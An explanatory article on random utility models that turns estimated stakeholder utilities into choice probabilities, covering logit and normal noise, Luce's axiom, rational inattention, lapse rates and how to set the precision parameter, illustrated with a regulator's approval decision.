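# Random utility models: turning a stakeholder's estimated utilities into choice probabilities

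## What a random utility model assumes

A random utility model assumes that a decision-maker picks the option with the highest utility, and that each option's utility is the sum of a stable part and a random part. Because of the random part, the model gives each option a probability instead of predicting a single choice. Transport planners use these models to forecast how many commuters will drive and how many will take the train, and market researchers use them to forecast which of several products people will buy. The same calculation works for any stakeholder (a person, organisation or AI system whose choice someone wants to predict), given an estimate of how much each option is worth to that stakeholder.

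Without the random part, the model would describe a stakeholder who maximises a fixed utility function and so takes the same option every time. He and Natenzon (2023) write in *Moderate Utility* that, in the standard economic model of the consumer, preferring one option to another means always finding it strictly better, and that economists often have to replace this preference with a probability between zero and one. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak observed in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) that a person facing the same options, in circumstances that seem the same in every relevant respect, does not always choose the same one. According to Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, the share of such reversals is substantial whether minutes or days separate the two choices. Even a perfectly consistent person would sometimes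 surprise an analyst, because the analyst never sees everything that matters to that person.

Davidson and Marschak considered ways to keep the fixed utility function. One can treat the theory as a standard of good reasoning and count every deviation as the person's mistake, but that doesn't help predict the deviations. One can say that the options were not the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. Or one can read every switch as a sign of indifference, but they thought this would make people indifferent between almost all options. They preferred to put choice probabilities into the theory itself and use them to measure utility.

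### Utility, rankings and scales

Utility is a number that stands for how much a stakeholder wants an option, all things considered. For example, a regulator may approve a company's application, approve it with conditions, or reject it, and an analyst has estimated her utilities for these options at 2, 1.5 and 0.

On an ordinal scale, these numbers mean only that the regulator ranks full approval first, conditions second and rejection last, so 100, 1 and 0 would do just as well. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps also matter. Her preference for conditions over rejection (a gap of 1.5) is three times as strong as her preference for full approval over conditions (a gap of 0.5). The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but changing them leaves the ratio of one gap to another unchanged.

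For much of the twentieth century, economists treated utility as only a ranking of options. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) traces how consumer theory came to rest on indifference curves after John Hicks and Roy Allen's work of 1934, an approach economists usually associated with the view that utility can't be measured. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived measurement in 1944 by showing that if a person's choices among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, those choices determine a utility scale, except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary.

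Davidson and Marschak showed that a scale can also come from choice frequencies, with no gambles involved. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a person who must choose between a and b takes a. They called u a utility function if, for any four options,

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

A more lopsided choice thus indicates a wider gap in utility. The idea came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, where an old adage held that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people notice them always or never. The exception is needed because nearly everyone takes six cents over five cents every time, and a large sum of money over nothing every time, yet the two gaps in utility are clearly not equal. Davidson and Marschak therefore assumed that no choice probability is exactly 0 or 1. They admitted that this excludes some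 obvious cases and that they had no solution.

Converting utilities to probabilities reverses this reasoning and needs a cardinal scale for the same reason. A small disturbance can reverse a preference when the utilities differ by 0.5, but will seldom do so when they differ by 2. A ranking alone doesn't show which preference is more easily reversed.

### The model

Let V_i be the systematic utility of option i, which is the estimated, non-random part, and let ε_i be the noise. Total utility is

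U_i = V_i + ε_i,

and the stakeholder picks the option whose total is highest. The choice probability of option i is the probability that this happens:

P_i = Pr(V_i + ε_i > V_j + ε_j for every other option j).

Moving the terms around gives an equivalent form that is often easier to think with:

P_i = Pr(ε_j − ε_i < V_i − V_j for every other option j).

Option i wins when no rival receives enough extra noise to close the gap. Here are three invented draws of noise for the regulator.

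| Draw | Approve | Approve with conditions | Reject | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | Approve |
| B | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | Conditions |
| C | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 0 + 1.7 = 1.7 | Reject |

Draws like A should be the most common and draws like C rare, since the regulator rejects only when the noise makes up a gap of 2. The exact frequencies depend on the distribution of the noise. Under the logit model, the most widely used version, the probabilities are proportional to exp(βV), where β is a precision that grows as the noise shrinks. At β = 1, the regulator has a 57% chance of approving, a 35% chance of attaching conditions and an 8% chance of rejecting.

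Adding a constant to every V leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If each utility rises by 10, the difference between options i and j is still (V_i + 10) − (V_j + 10) = V_i − V_j, and the second form of the probability depends only on these differences. Utilities of 12, 11.5 and 10 therefore give the same 57, 35 and 8%. An analyst may set any option's utility to zero and measure the others from it, as in the example, where rejection has utility zero.

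*Static Discrete Choice Models* points out that multiplying total utility by a positive number also leaves every probability unchanged, but total utility includes the noise. If the analyst doubles only the V's, the leading option becomes more likely to be chosen. So the analyst can't convert a gap of 0.5 between two V's into a choice probability without knowing how large the noise is on the same scale. This is easy to overlook when the utilities come from a rating exercise or a set of gambles, because both can produce a valid cardinal scale whose unit has no known relation to the noise.

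Changing the gaps between utilities also changes the forecast, even if their order stays the same. Suppose approval with conditions has a utility of 0.2 instead of 1.5. The ranking is the same, but the logit probabilities at β = 1 become 77%, 13% and 10%.

A random utility model does not always satisfy Davidson and Marschak's condition that equal utility gaps give equal choice probabilities. It does if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, because the difference between any two of them then has the same distribution, and the probability that i beats j depends only on V_i − V_j. If one option has noisier utility than the rest, perhaps because the stakeholder hardly knows it, two pairs with the same gap can have different probabilities.

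In the common versions of the model, which use normally distributed noise or the noise behind the logit model, every option has some chance of being chosen, even five cents when the alternative is six. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen treated such cases separately in a 1958 model that Lenfant describes. In that model, a person always chooses a bundle that has more of one good and no less of any other, however small the difference. Choice probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 only when neither bundle is better in this sense.

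### What the noise stands for

The formula doesn't specify where the noise comes from, and people who use it have interpreted the noise in at least three ways. Suppose the noise is a little over half as large as before (a precision of about 1.8), which gives the regulator a 70% probability of approving. The meaning of that 70% depends on the source of the noise.

The oldest reading places the randomness inside one person. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer comparing specimens such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. The same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, so Thurstone reasoned that the observer's internal response to each specimen must fluctuate. Each specimen has a most common value on a psychological scale and a spread around it, and the observer judges A better than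 B when A's momentary value is higher. Replacing perceived excellence with utility gives the random utility model, where V is the most common value and ε is the deviation from it on a given occasion. On this reading, a 70% probability of approval means that if the same regulator could face the same file many times, she would approve it about seven times in ten.

It does not mean that she would be right seven times in ten. In another paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone noted that many comparisons have no objective standard of correctness, so the proportions in his law are only proportions of similar judgments. He also saw that fluctuations need not be independent. A reader in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting samples at once. Noise can change the regulator's choice only by moving the options relative to each other. A mood that lifted all three by the same amount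 would leave her choice unchanged, like the added constant above.

Lenfant credits Georgescu-Roegen with the first probabilistic account of preference in economics. In 1936 he introduced the probability that a consumer shown the same two alternatives several times ranks one above the other. Economists almost entirely ignored the idea until the 1950s, when experiments on choice made inconsistency hard to dismiss. In 1960 H. D. Block and Marschak gave the general form of a random utility function, which can be stated without utilities. Three options have six possible rankings, and each ranking has a probability. The probability that the regulator approves is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put approval first.

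Lenfant presents Marschak's rankings as belonging to one subject who switches between them. With the same arithmetic, each ranking could instead belong permanently to some share of a population, which gives the noise its second meaning. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, describe this as the case where the analyst lacks data on individual choices and sees only their distribution across a population. Then 70% means that seven in ten regulators of this kind would approve, and each of them might be entirely consistent.

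Thurstone had already extended his law to groups in which each judge compares each pair only once. He thought this extension less certain than the single-observer case, but safe to assume so long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen. The same caution applies to stakeholders. If 70% of regulators favour approval on principle and 30% oppose it on principle, an average utility with noise around it can reproduce those totals without describing any of the regulators.

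The third meaning is the usual one in econometrics, and it spread with the work of Daniel McFadden. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* circulated as a Berkeley working paper in November 1972 and appeared in print in 1974. By the 1980s, on Lenfant's account, probabilistic models of choice had become standard practice in economics, largely through the logit model. Under this meaning, the stakeholder knows what she wants and picks it, but the analyst sees only some of what matters to her. V covers the factors the analyst can see, such as the applicant's safety record, and ε covers the rest, such as a telephone call from the minister. A figure of 70% then means that, among cases that look the same to the analyst, about seven in ten end in approval. The regulator may have no doubt about this case, and an analyst who learned of the telephone call would have to revise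 the probability.

All three readings use the same formula, so a single round of decisions cannot distinguish them, but their predictions can differ when decisions are repeated. Suppose the regulator receives two identical applications some months apart. If her judgment fluctuates independently from one occasion to the next, the chance that she approves both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the noise stands for a lasting attitude that the analyst cannot see, the chance is 70%, because she will make the same decision both times. The population reading also gives 70% for one regulator deciding twice, but 49% for two regulators drawn at random. An analyst who forecasts a series of decisions by one stakeholder and treats the noise as independent each time, when much of it is permanent, will be too confident that the results will average out.

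In practice, the sources of noise mix. Choices that reverse within minutes are hard to explain by lasting attitudes, so some of the noise does vary within the person. On Lenfant's reading, however, Marschak's main result was that observed choices cannot show whether someone wavers between two options because they are equally attractive or because he does not know enough to compare them properly. The difference matters for prediction because learning more may reduce the stakeholder's ignorance but will not remove a true tie.

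### The order of the work

A forecast for the regulator starts with the list of options, because their probabilities must add up to one. If she can also postpone the decision but the list omits this, the forecast wrongly divides the probability of postponement among the other three options. The analyst next needs estimates of the regulator's utilities, which are uncertain and may be based on her past decisions, interviews, expert judgment or a language model's answers. The analyst then chooses a distribution for the noise and sets the precision, preferably from the regulator's past choices, because the utilities alone do not determine it. Finally, the analyst checks the resulting probabilities against choices that were not used to set them. This check needs many decisions, because a single approval or rejection cannot show whether 70% was a good forecast. Of the decisions given a 70% chance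 of approval, about seven in ten should end in approval.

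## Choosing the noise distribution

After estimating the regulator's utilities, an analyst still has to choose a distribution for the random part of each one. Most applied work uses either Gumbel noise, which leads to the logit formula, or normal noise, which leads to Thurstone's model. The logit formula is easy to calculate. Thurstone's model takes more computing, but it can represent options whose noise terms have different variances or are correlated.

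### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

The Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential or type I extreme value distribution, is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Hydrologists use it for maxima, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. With precision β, the probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−βx)).

The noise has variance π²/(6β²), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.28 at β = 1. Its mean is 0.58/β instead of zero, but this adds the same constant to every option's utility, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities.

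In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) gives a short proof that the logit formula follows if each option's noise is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. The proof treats the choice as a race in which the option with the highest utility finishes first.

Let T_i = e^(−βU_i), where U_i is the total utility of option i. T_i falls as U_i rises, so the option with the highest utility has the smallest T. We can picture T_i as the time when option i's bell first rings, and the regulator chooses the option whose bell rings first.

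The next step finds the distribution of these ringing times. T_i is later than t exactly when U_i is below −ln(t)/β, which means that ε_i is below −ln(t)/β − V_i. Putting this value into the Gumbel formula gives

Pr(T_i > t) = exp(−w_i t), where w_i = e^(βV_i).

This waiting time is exponential with rate w_i, as in radioactive decay. The bell for an option with a higher V tends to ring sooner.

Option i wins if its bell rings at some time t while all the others are still silent. The probability density of the first event is w_i e^(−w_i t), and each rival j is still silent with probability e^(−w_j t). Multiplying these together and adding up over all possible times gives

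P_i = ∫ w_i e^(−(w_1 + … + w_n)t) dt = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Replacing each w by its definition gives the logit formula:

P_i = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j).

For the regulator at β = 1, the calculation looks like this.

| Option | V | exp(V) | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 | 7.389 | 7.389 / 12.871 = 0.574 |
| Approve with conditions | 1.5 | 4.482 | 4.482 / 12.871 = 0.348 |
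| Reject | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 12.871 = 0.078 |

Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* reaches the same formula by comparing an option with the best of the others. If several independent Gumbel utilities have the same β, their maximum also has a Gumbel distribution, so the other options can be treated as a single option with systematic utility (1/β) ln Σ exp(βV_j), summed over those options. In the regulator's case, the two alternatives to full approval (1.5 and 0) are together equivalent to one option with utility ln(4.482 + 1) = 1.70. This is higher than the utility of either alone because either could receive a high noise draw. Full approval's utility is 0.30 higher still, which gives it a probability of 0.574, as before. If one option's noise has a different spread, the maximum no longer has a Gumbel distribution and the logit formula no longer holds.

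With only two options, the formula becomes

P(i, j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_i − V_j))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank competitors from match results, with w_i as the strength of competitor i. If the regulator could only approve or attach conditions, she would approve with probability 7.389/(7.389 + 4.482) = 0.622. This probability follows the logistic distribution as the utility gap changes. The distribution is symmetric because subtracting one Gumbel draw from the other cancels their skew.

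### Normal noise

Thurstone assumed that an observer's internal responses follow a normal distribution. Applied to utilities, this means that option 1 has a total utility with mean μ1 and standard deviation σ1, and option 2 has one with mean μ2 and standard deviation σ2. The means play the part of the V's. If the two are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ1 − μ2 and variance σ1² + σ2². The stakeholder takes option 1 when this difference is above zero, so

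P = Φ((μ1 − μ2) / √(σ1² + σ2²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

To compare the normal model with the logit model, the analyst has to give the noise the same variance in both. At β = 1, each Gumbel draw has variance π²/6, or 1.645, so the difference between two draws has variance 3.29 and standard deviation 1.81. For a utility gap of 0.5, the probability of choosing the better option is then Φ(0.5/1.81) = 0.609 under the normal model and 0.622 under the logit model. The next table shows how often the stakeholder chooses the worse of two options as the gap widens.

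| Utility gap | Logit | Normal, same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0005% |

The two models' choice probabilities differ by at most about 2.3 percentage points, when the utility gap is near 1.25. An error of 0.13 in the estimated gap would change the logit probability by as much, and few estimates of a stakeholder's utilities are that accurate.

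Real choices between pairs seldom show which model is right. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a table showing that the logit and normal models predict nearly the same choices, and Yellott reports that many pair comparisons published by Dawkins in 1969 fit both models very well. They also fit Dawkins's own model, in which each option has a threshold and the person chooses among the options whose thresholds are below a randomly varying level of excitation. The models differ in how they combine probabilities. Suppose someone takes A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. The logit model multiplies the odds (4 × 4 = 16 to 1) and predicts that A beats C 94.1% of the time. The normal model adds the corresponding distances on the normal curve and predicts 95.4%, while Dawkins's model predicts 92%. Telling 94.1% from 95.4% with much confidence would take more than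 a thousand repetitions of the choice between A and C.

### Where the two models part

When the utility gap is large, the normal model gives the worse option a much smaller probability than logit does. The logit probability is five times as high at a gap of 6 and about 65 times as high at a gap of 8. This doesn't matter for a forecast of the most likely decision, but it matters a great deal if the unlikely option would be a disaster, because that option's probability depends on the shape of a tail that hardly any data can check.

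Normal noise can also have a different spread for each option. Suppose the regulator has never rejected an application, and her feelings about rejection vary three times as much as her feelings about approval. If approval's utility is 2 higher, the chance that she chooses rejection over approval rises from 13.5% to 31%. The logit formula can't represent this because it has one β for all options. An analyst who lowered β to get the same 31% would also make the regulator look more erratic between approval and conditions, even though her feelings about those two vary no more than before.

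Correlation also matters because it changes the variance of the difference between two options' noise, which is σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2 when the correlation is ρ. Full approval and conditional approval may rise and fall together with the regulator's confidence in the company, while rejection moves separately. If the noise in the two forms of approval has a correlation of 0.8, the gap of 0.5 means full approval beats conditional approval 73% of the time instead of 61%, because most of the noise is shared and can't change their order.

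A correlation that is the same for every pair of options has no such effect. Yellott shows that if all the options have equal variances and equal correlations, the normal model makes the same predictions as one with independent noise of smaller variance. The shared noise shifts every option's utility equally, so it doesn't change which option ranks highest. An analyst therefore needs the correlated model only when some options share more noise than others, as close variants often do.

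With three or more options, normal noise has no formula as simple as the logit one. The analyst has to compute an integral numerically, or draw many sets of random utilities and count how often each option has the highest. With independent normal noise of the same variance as before, the regulator's probabilities are 57.1% for approval, 36.3% for conditions and 6.6% for rejection, compared with 57.4%, 34.8% and 7.8% under logit. The choice of distribution alone makes little difference here, but unequal variances or correlated noise could change the forecast much more.

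### Luce's axiom

Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 without assuming anything about noise. His choice axiom requires that the odds between two options be the same in every set that contains both, a property now called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the regulator is 1.65 times as likely to approve outright as to attach conditions, that ratio must stay the same when rejection is removed from her options or postponement is added.

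The axiom implies the formula, provided that no probability is zero. Let w_i be the odds of option i against a fixed reference option, such as rejection. For the regulator, w is 7.39 for approval, 4.48 for conditions and 1 for rejection. By the axiom, the odds between any two options i and j are w_i/w_j in every set. Since the probabilities in a set add up to one, the probability of option i is w_i divided by the sum of the w's in that set.

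The axiom justifies these proportional shares, but it doesn't determine how the weights relate to utilities obtained separately. Using the utilities 2, 1.5 and 0 directly as weights would also keep the odds between approval and conditions constant, and would give probabilities of 57%, 43% and 0%. Adding 10 to every utility would change these to 36%, 34% and 30%, even though the added constant has no meaning. Exponential weights avoid this problem. If the odds between two options may depend only on the difference between their utilities, the weights must have the form exp(βV), up to a common factor.

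Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that independent Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's choice axiom, and Yellott then worked out whether any other noise does. Other distributions also work for choices between pairs, because their differences are exactly logistic, though the known example is complicated and implausible as a theory of choice. Once the experiment includes sets of three options as well as pairs, only Gumbel noise works, provided that the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. The result fails without independence, because adding the same random term to every option's utility leaves the choices unchanged, whatever that term's distribution.

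The theorem makes the choice of Gumbel noise less arbitrary, because it links the distribution to a pattern that an analyst can look for in choices. Yellott also derived the distribution from a weaker condition. Someone offered coffee, tea or milk should be just as likely to take coffee from a tray with k identical cups of each drink as from a tray with one of each. Only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same spread as a single draw and is shifted upwards by the same amount for each drink. The highest of k normal draws varies less as k grows, so the favourite drink would be chosen more often. The logit formula can still be badly wrong when only the coffee is duplicated.

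Thurstone never considered Gumbel noise. He chose the normal distribution tentatively in 1927 and suggested that others try alternatives such as a triangular one. The Gumbel distribution became prominent only after 1928, when Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed that it is one of three possible limiting distributions for the largest of many random draws. Yellott speculated that Thurstone might have chosen Gumbel noise if he had started from the example of the drinks.

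### Deliberate randomness

The logit formula can also describe someone who chooses the probabilities themselves. In Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, the decision-maker picks the probabilities p_i that maximise

Σ V_i p_i − Σ c(p_i),

where the first sum is expected utility and c is a convex cost function. This cost makes extreme probabilities unattractive, so the decision-maker spreads some probability over inferior options.

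The cost function c(p) = (1/β) p ln p leads to logit. The sum of p ln p over all options is the negative of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so the decision-maker in effect gets a bonus for entropy. At the best mixture, moving a little probability from one option to another can't raise the total, so V_i − (1/β)(ln p_i + 1) must be equal for all options. Therefore ln p_i equals βV_i plus a constant, and p_i is proportional to exp(βV_i).

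In the regulator's case at β = 1, approving with certainty has an expected utility of 2 and zero entropy, for a total of 2. The logit mixture has an expected utility of 1.67 and an entropy of 0.88, for a total of 2.55, the highest total of any mixture.

A regulator might randomise on purpose, as people appear to do in experiments cited by Fudenberg and colleagues. They also mention another reading, in which the decision-maker accepts some errors because preventing them would take more effort than it is worth. On this reading, a regulator with little time for a minor application would have a lower β than the same regulator handling a major one. The model can also describe someone who is unsure of her own utilities and hedges against the worst case.

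Other cost functions give other formulas. With a quadratic cost, c(p) = p², the regulator approves 62.5% of the time, attaches conditions 37.5% of the time and never rejects. This may suit a stakeholder who rules out bad options entirely, since Gumbel and normal noise both give every option some chance of being chosen.

Fudenberg and colleagues restrict their main analysis to costs that give every option a positive probability. They show that choices fit this version of the model exactly when some continuous, increasing rescaling of the probabilities makes the ratio between any two options constant across menus. Logit is the case that needs no rescaling. Even the general version is quite restrictive, because if one option is more likely than another in one menu, it must be more likely in every menu that contains both.

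These models overlap with random utility models (logit is both), but neither group contains the other. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed that, with known utilities and a fixed menu, any sufficiently smooth random utility model gives the same choice probabilities as maximizing expected utility minus a convex cost. An analyst forecasting one decision from one menu therefore can't tell from the choice probabilities whether the stakeholder experiences random shocks or deliberately spreads her choices, though the distinction starts to matter when the menu changes.

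### Costly attention and prior beliefs

A stakeholder may also choose unpredictably because she hasn't studied the options thoroughly. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who doesn't know what each option is worth and can find out only at a cost. She decides what to investigate and how closely, then acts on what she learns. They measure the cost by how much the investigation reduces her uncertainty, using Shannon entropy. Her best strategy then produces choice probabilities of the form

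P_i = q_i exp(βV_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(βV_j).

V_i is now the true value of option i in the case at hand, which she knows only partly. The easier information is to get, the higher β is. The new term, q_i, is her probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the cases she thinks possible. Her optimal strategy determines q_i, so it depends on her prior beliefs and the analyst can't set it freely.

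The ordinary logit formula is the special case in which all the q's are equal, which happens when the options look alike to her before she investigates. A regulator's options seldom look alike in this way. Suppose her beliefs about applications lead her to approve 20% outright, attach conditions to 60% and reject 20%. For an application with the usual values of 2, 1.5 and 0, the weights are 0.2 × 7.389, 0.6 × 4.482 and 0.2 × 1. She attaches conditions with probability 62% and approves outright with probability 34%, even though full approval is worth more to her. Her usual decision has an advantage because checking whether this application deserves an exception takes work.

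An analyst who believes in this mechanism must estimate the regulator's usual choice frequencies as well as her utilities. Past decisions can be used for this if the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones. If the regulator expects a different mix, perhaps because the law has changed, the old frequencies no longer give the right q's. The analyst should also check whether the V's were estimated from the same past decisions, because they may then already reflect the regulator's habits, and multiplying by the q's would count those habits twice.

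An entropy penalty on information is one of many ways to model limited attention. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that with other penalties, and for one given prior, limited attention can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise. So limited attention favours logit only when combined with the entropy penalty and a prior that treats the options alike.

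### Lapses

People sometimes tick the wrong box, misread a question or stop paying attention. Psychologists who study perception allow for this with a lapse rate, a fixed chance that the person responds at random whatever the options are worth. With lapse rate ℓ and n options, the choice probability becomes

(1 − ℓ) P_i + ℓ/n,

where P_i comes from the logit or normal model. A lapse rate of 2% changes the regulator's original forecast by less than one percentage point for any option.

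Lapses change the probabilities of very bad options by a much larger factor. Suppose the regulator could also revoke the company's existing licence, with a utility of −6. At β = 1, the logit probability of revocation is about 1 in 5,200. A lapse rate of 2%, spread evenly over four options, adds half a percentage point and raises the probability to about 1 in 190. Lowering the utility from −6 to −10 would then make almost no difference, because nearly all of the probability already comes from lapses.

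The lapse rate also hides much of the difference between the tails of the two noise distributions. With two options and a gap of 6, the worse option has a 0.25% chance of being chosen under logit noise and a 0.05% chance under normal noise. A 2% lapse rate raises these to 1.24% and 1.05%.

If the model leaves out lapses that do occur, a single careless choice of a terrible option can look like evidence that the stakeholder is erratic in general. An analyst fitting β to her past choices would then lower it for all of them, including those that showed good judgment.

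Spreading lapses evenly over the list assumes that each option is equally likely to be chosen by mistake. If the analyst splits revocation into three variants, the list has six options and the total lapse probability for revocation rises from 0.5% to 1%, even though the regulator is no more careless. Slips may also favour the first option on a form, or whatever happens if nobody acts. And 2% is probably far too high for revoking a licence if several officials have to sign the order. Where a rare choice matters most, the analyst should estimate the chance of a slip from how the decision is made.

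### Which noise to assume

The logit model is a reasonable default when the options are clearly different and the analyst has no reason to think that one has noisier utility than the rest. It needs only one extra number, β, and the arithmetic is easy to check. Luce's axiom, the entropy bonus and the entropy cost of attention with a symmetric prior all lead to the logit formula, but their agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence that people choose this way, because all three build in the constant odds that make the formula simple.

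If the random part of utility is the sum of many small, unrelated influences, it should be roughly normal by the central limit theorem. But with equal variances and no correlation, normal noise gives nearly the same probabilities as logit, except at extreme probabilities, so it is rarely worth the extra computation. Normal noise is more useful when the analyst knows something about the options that implies correlation or unequal variances, such as that two of them share most of their features or that the stakeholder has little experience of one. The analyst should then be able to say roughly how large the correlation or extra variance is. Choices from a single list provide little information about either, so a flexible model with invented values may do worse than plain logit.

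A lapse rate can be added to either distribution, and it makes most sense for quick, routine or anonymous choices, such as answers to a long questionnaire. The attention formula, with its unequal q's, suits a stakeholder who habitually takes one option. For a stakeholder who never considers certain options, it is better to leave those options off the list or use a cost function that allows zero probabilities.

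## Setting how noisy the choices are

The logit formula needs a value for the precision β, and changing β can alter a forecast as much as changing the utilities. For the regulator's utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities.

| β | Approve | Approve with conditions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.363 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
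| 2 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.00004 |

The ranking is the same at every positive β, but rejection is 13 times as likely at β = 0.5 as at β = 2. An analyst who fixed β at 1 would have to quadruple every utility gap to produce the same difference, for example by changing utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 to 4, 3 and 0. Few analysts would accept an error of that size in the utilities, but it is easy to leave β at 1 because it is a convenient default.

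### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

The formula contains β and V only as a product. Utilities of 4, 3 and 0 with β = 0.5 give exactly the same probabilities as utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0 with β = 1, so an analyst can't tell the two cases apart from observed choices, however many there are.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran into this when they estimated what language models care about in medical diagnosis. Each model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and the researchers fitted a logit model to find the costs that best explained its choices. Citing Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice, they fixed the size of the noise at 1 and interpreted only ratios, such as how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The ratios stay the same whatever the true size of the noise. (Their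 β divides the costs, so it is the reciprocal of the precision used here. Papers differ on this, which matters to anyone copying a number from one.)

The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, also set the parameter to 1, but warn that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". The noise still exists, but the fitted utilities already include β. If an analyst estimated the regulator's utilities by fitting a logit model to her past choices, a forecast of similar choices should therefore use β = 1. Multiplying the utilities by another β would count the precision twice.

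Utilities from a rating exercise don't include β. Suppose an expert rates the regulator's options on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives approval 100, conditions 75 and rejection 0. These ratings have the same relative gaps as 2, 1.5 and 0. But at β = 1, the odds of approval over conditions are e^25, or about 72 billion to one. To reproduce the original forecast, the analyst needs β = 0.02. If the ratings run from 0 to 1 instead, she needs β = 2.

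*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits the logit formula to language models' moves in games, gives the general rule that multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted precision by s. It therefore also reports the precision multiplied by the average range of utilities in a decision, a product that doesn't depend on the units. For the regulator, this product is 2 on all three scales.

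Even a 0–1 scale has no fixed unit if the analyst sets its ends at the best and worst options on the list. Suppose she adds revocation of the company's licence, with a utility of −6 on the original scale. After rescaling, approval is still 1, but conditions rise from 0.75 to 0.94 and rejection from 0 to 0.75. To keep the odds among these three options unchanged, she has to raise β from 2 to 8.

The same confusion can spoil comparisons between groups. Suppose that in a logit model fitted to one group of regulators, the estimated utility of approval is 0.5 above that of conditions and 2 above that of rejection, and that the gaps for another group are 1 and 4. The second group may feel twice as strongly about everything, or it may have the same preferences and half as much noise. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed testing whether one group's coefficients are a constant multiple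 of the other's, as they are here, before concluding that their preferences differ.

Individuals within a group can also differ in how randomly they choose. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) describe an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is only variety in this randomness, and they built a model that allows for both. But Davis, Burton and Kragt pass on a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that, even with such a model, the data may not be enough to separate differences in taste from differences in randomness.

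### Fitting β to past choices

If the analyst has utilities from another source and a record of the stakeholder's choices, she can look for the β that makes those choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. In the simplest case, the regulator has faced 100 choices between two options whose utilities differ by 1, and she took the better one 73 times. The likelihood is

L(β) = p^73 (1 − p)^27, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

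The likelihood is highest when p equals the observed share, 0.73. With a utility gap of 1, the odds p/(1 − p) equal e^β, so β = ln(73/27), or about 1.0. For a gap of d, the analyst divides the logarithm by d.

Real records contain different menus and different gaps. The analyst then adds up the logarithm of the probability of each choice and maximises

Σ_t [βV_chosen,t − ln Σ_j exp(βV_j,t)],

where t runs over past decisions and j over the options in each. At the maximum, the average utility of the options the stakeholder actually took equals the average that the model predicts. Suppose all the regulator's past decisions involved the same three options, with utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0. If the options she took had an average utility of 1.67, the best-fitting β is 1. An average of 1.48 would give β = 0.5, and 1.84 would give β = 2.

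Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used this method on a much larger record in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. They recruited 80 people online to play an attacker in 35 games each. In each game, the player chose one of eight gates, knowing each gate's reward, penalty and chance of having a guard behind it. The researchers used the expected payoff as the utility. They show that the log-likelihood has only one peak, so an ordinary search routine will find the best β. They fitted one β to all 80 people, but with enough decisions an analyst can also fit one to a single person, as *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) does for each player of a similar game.

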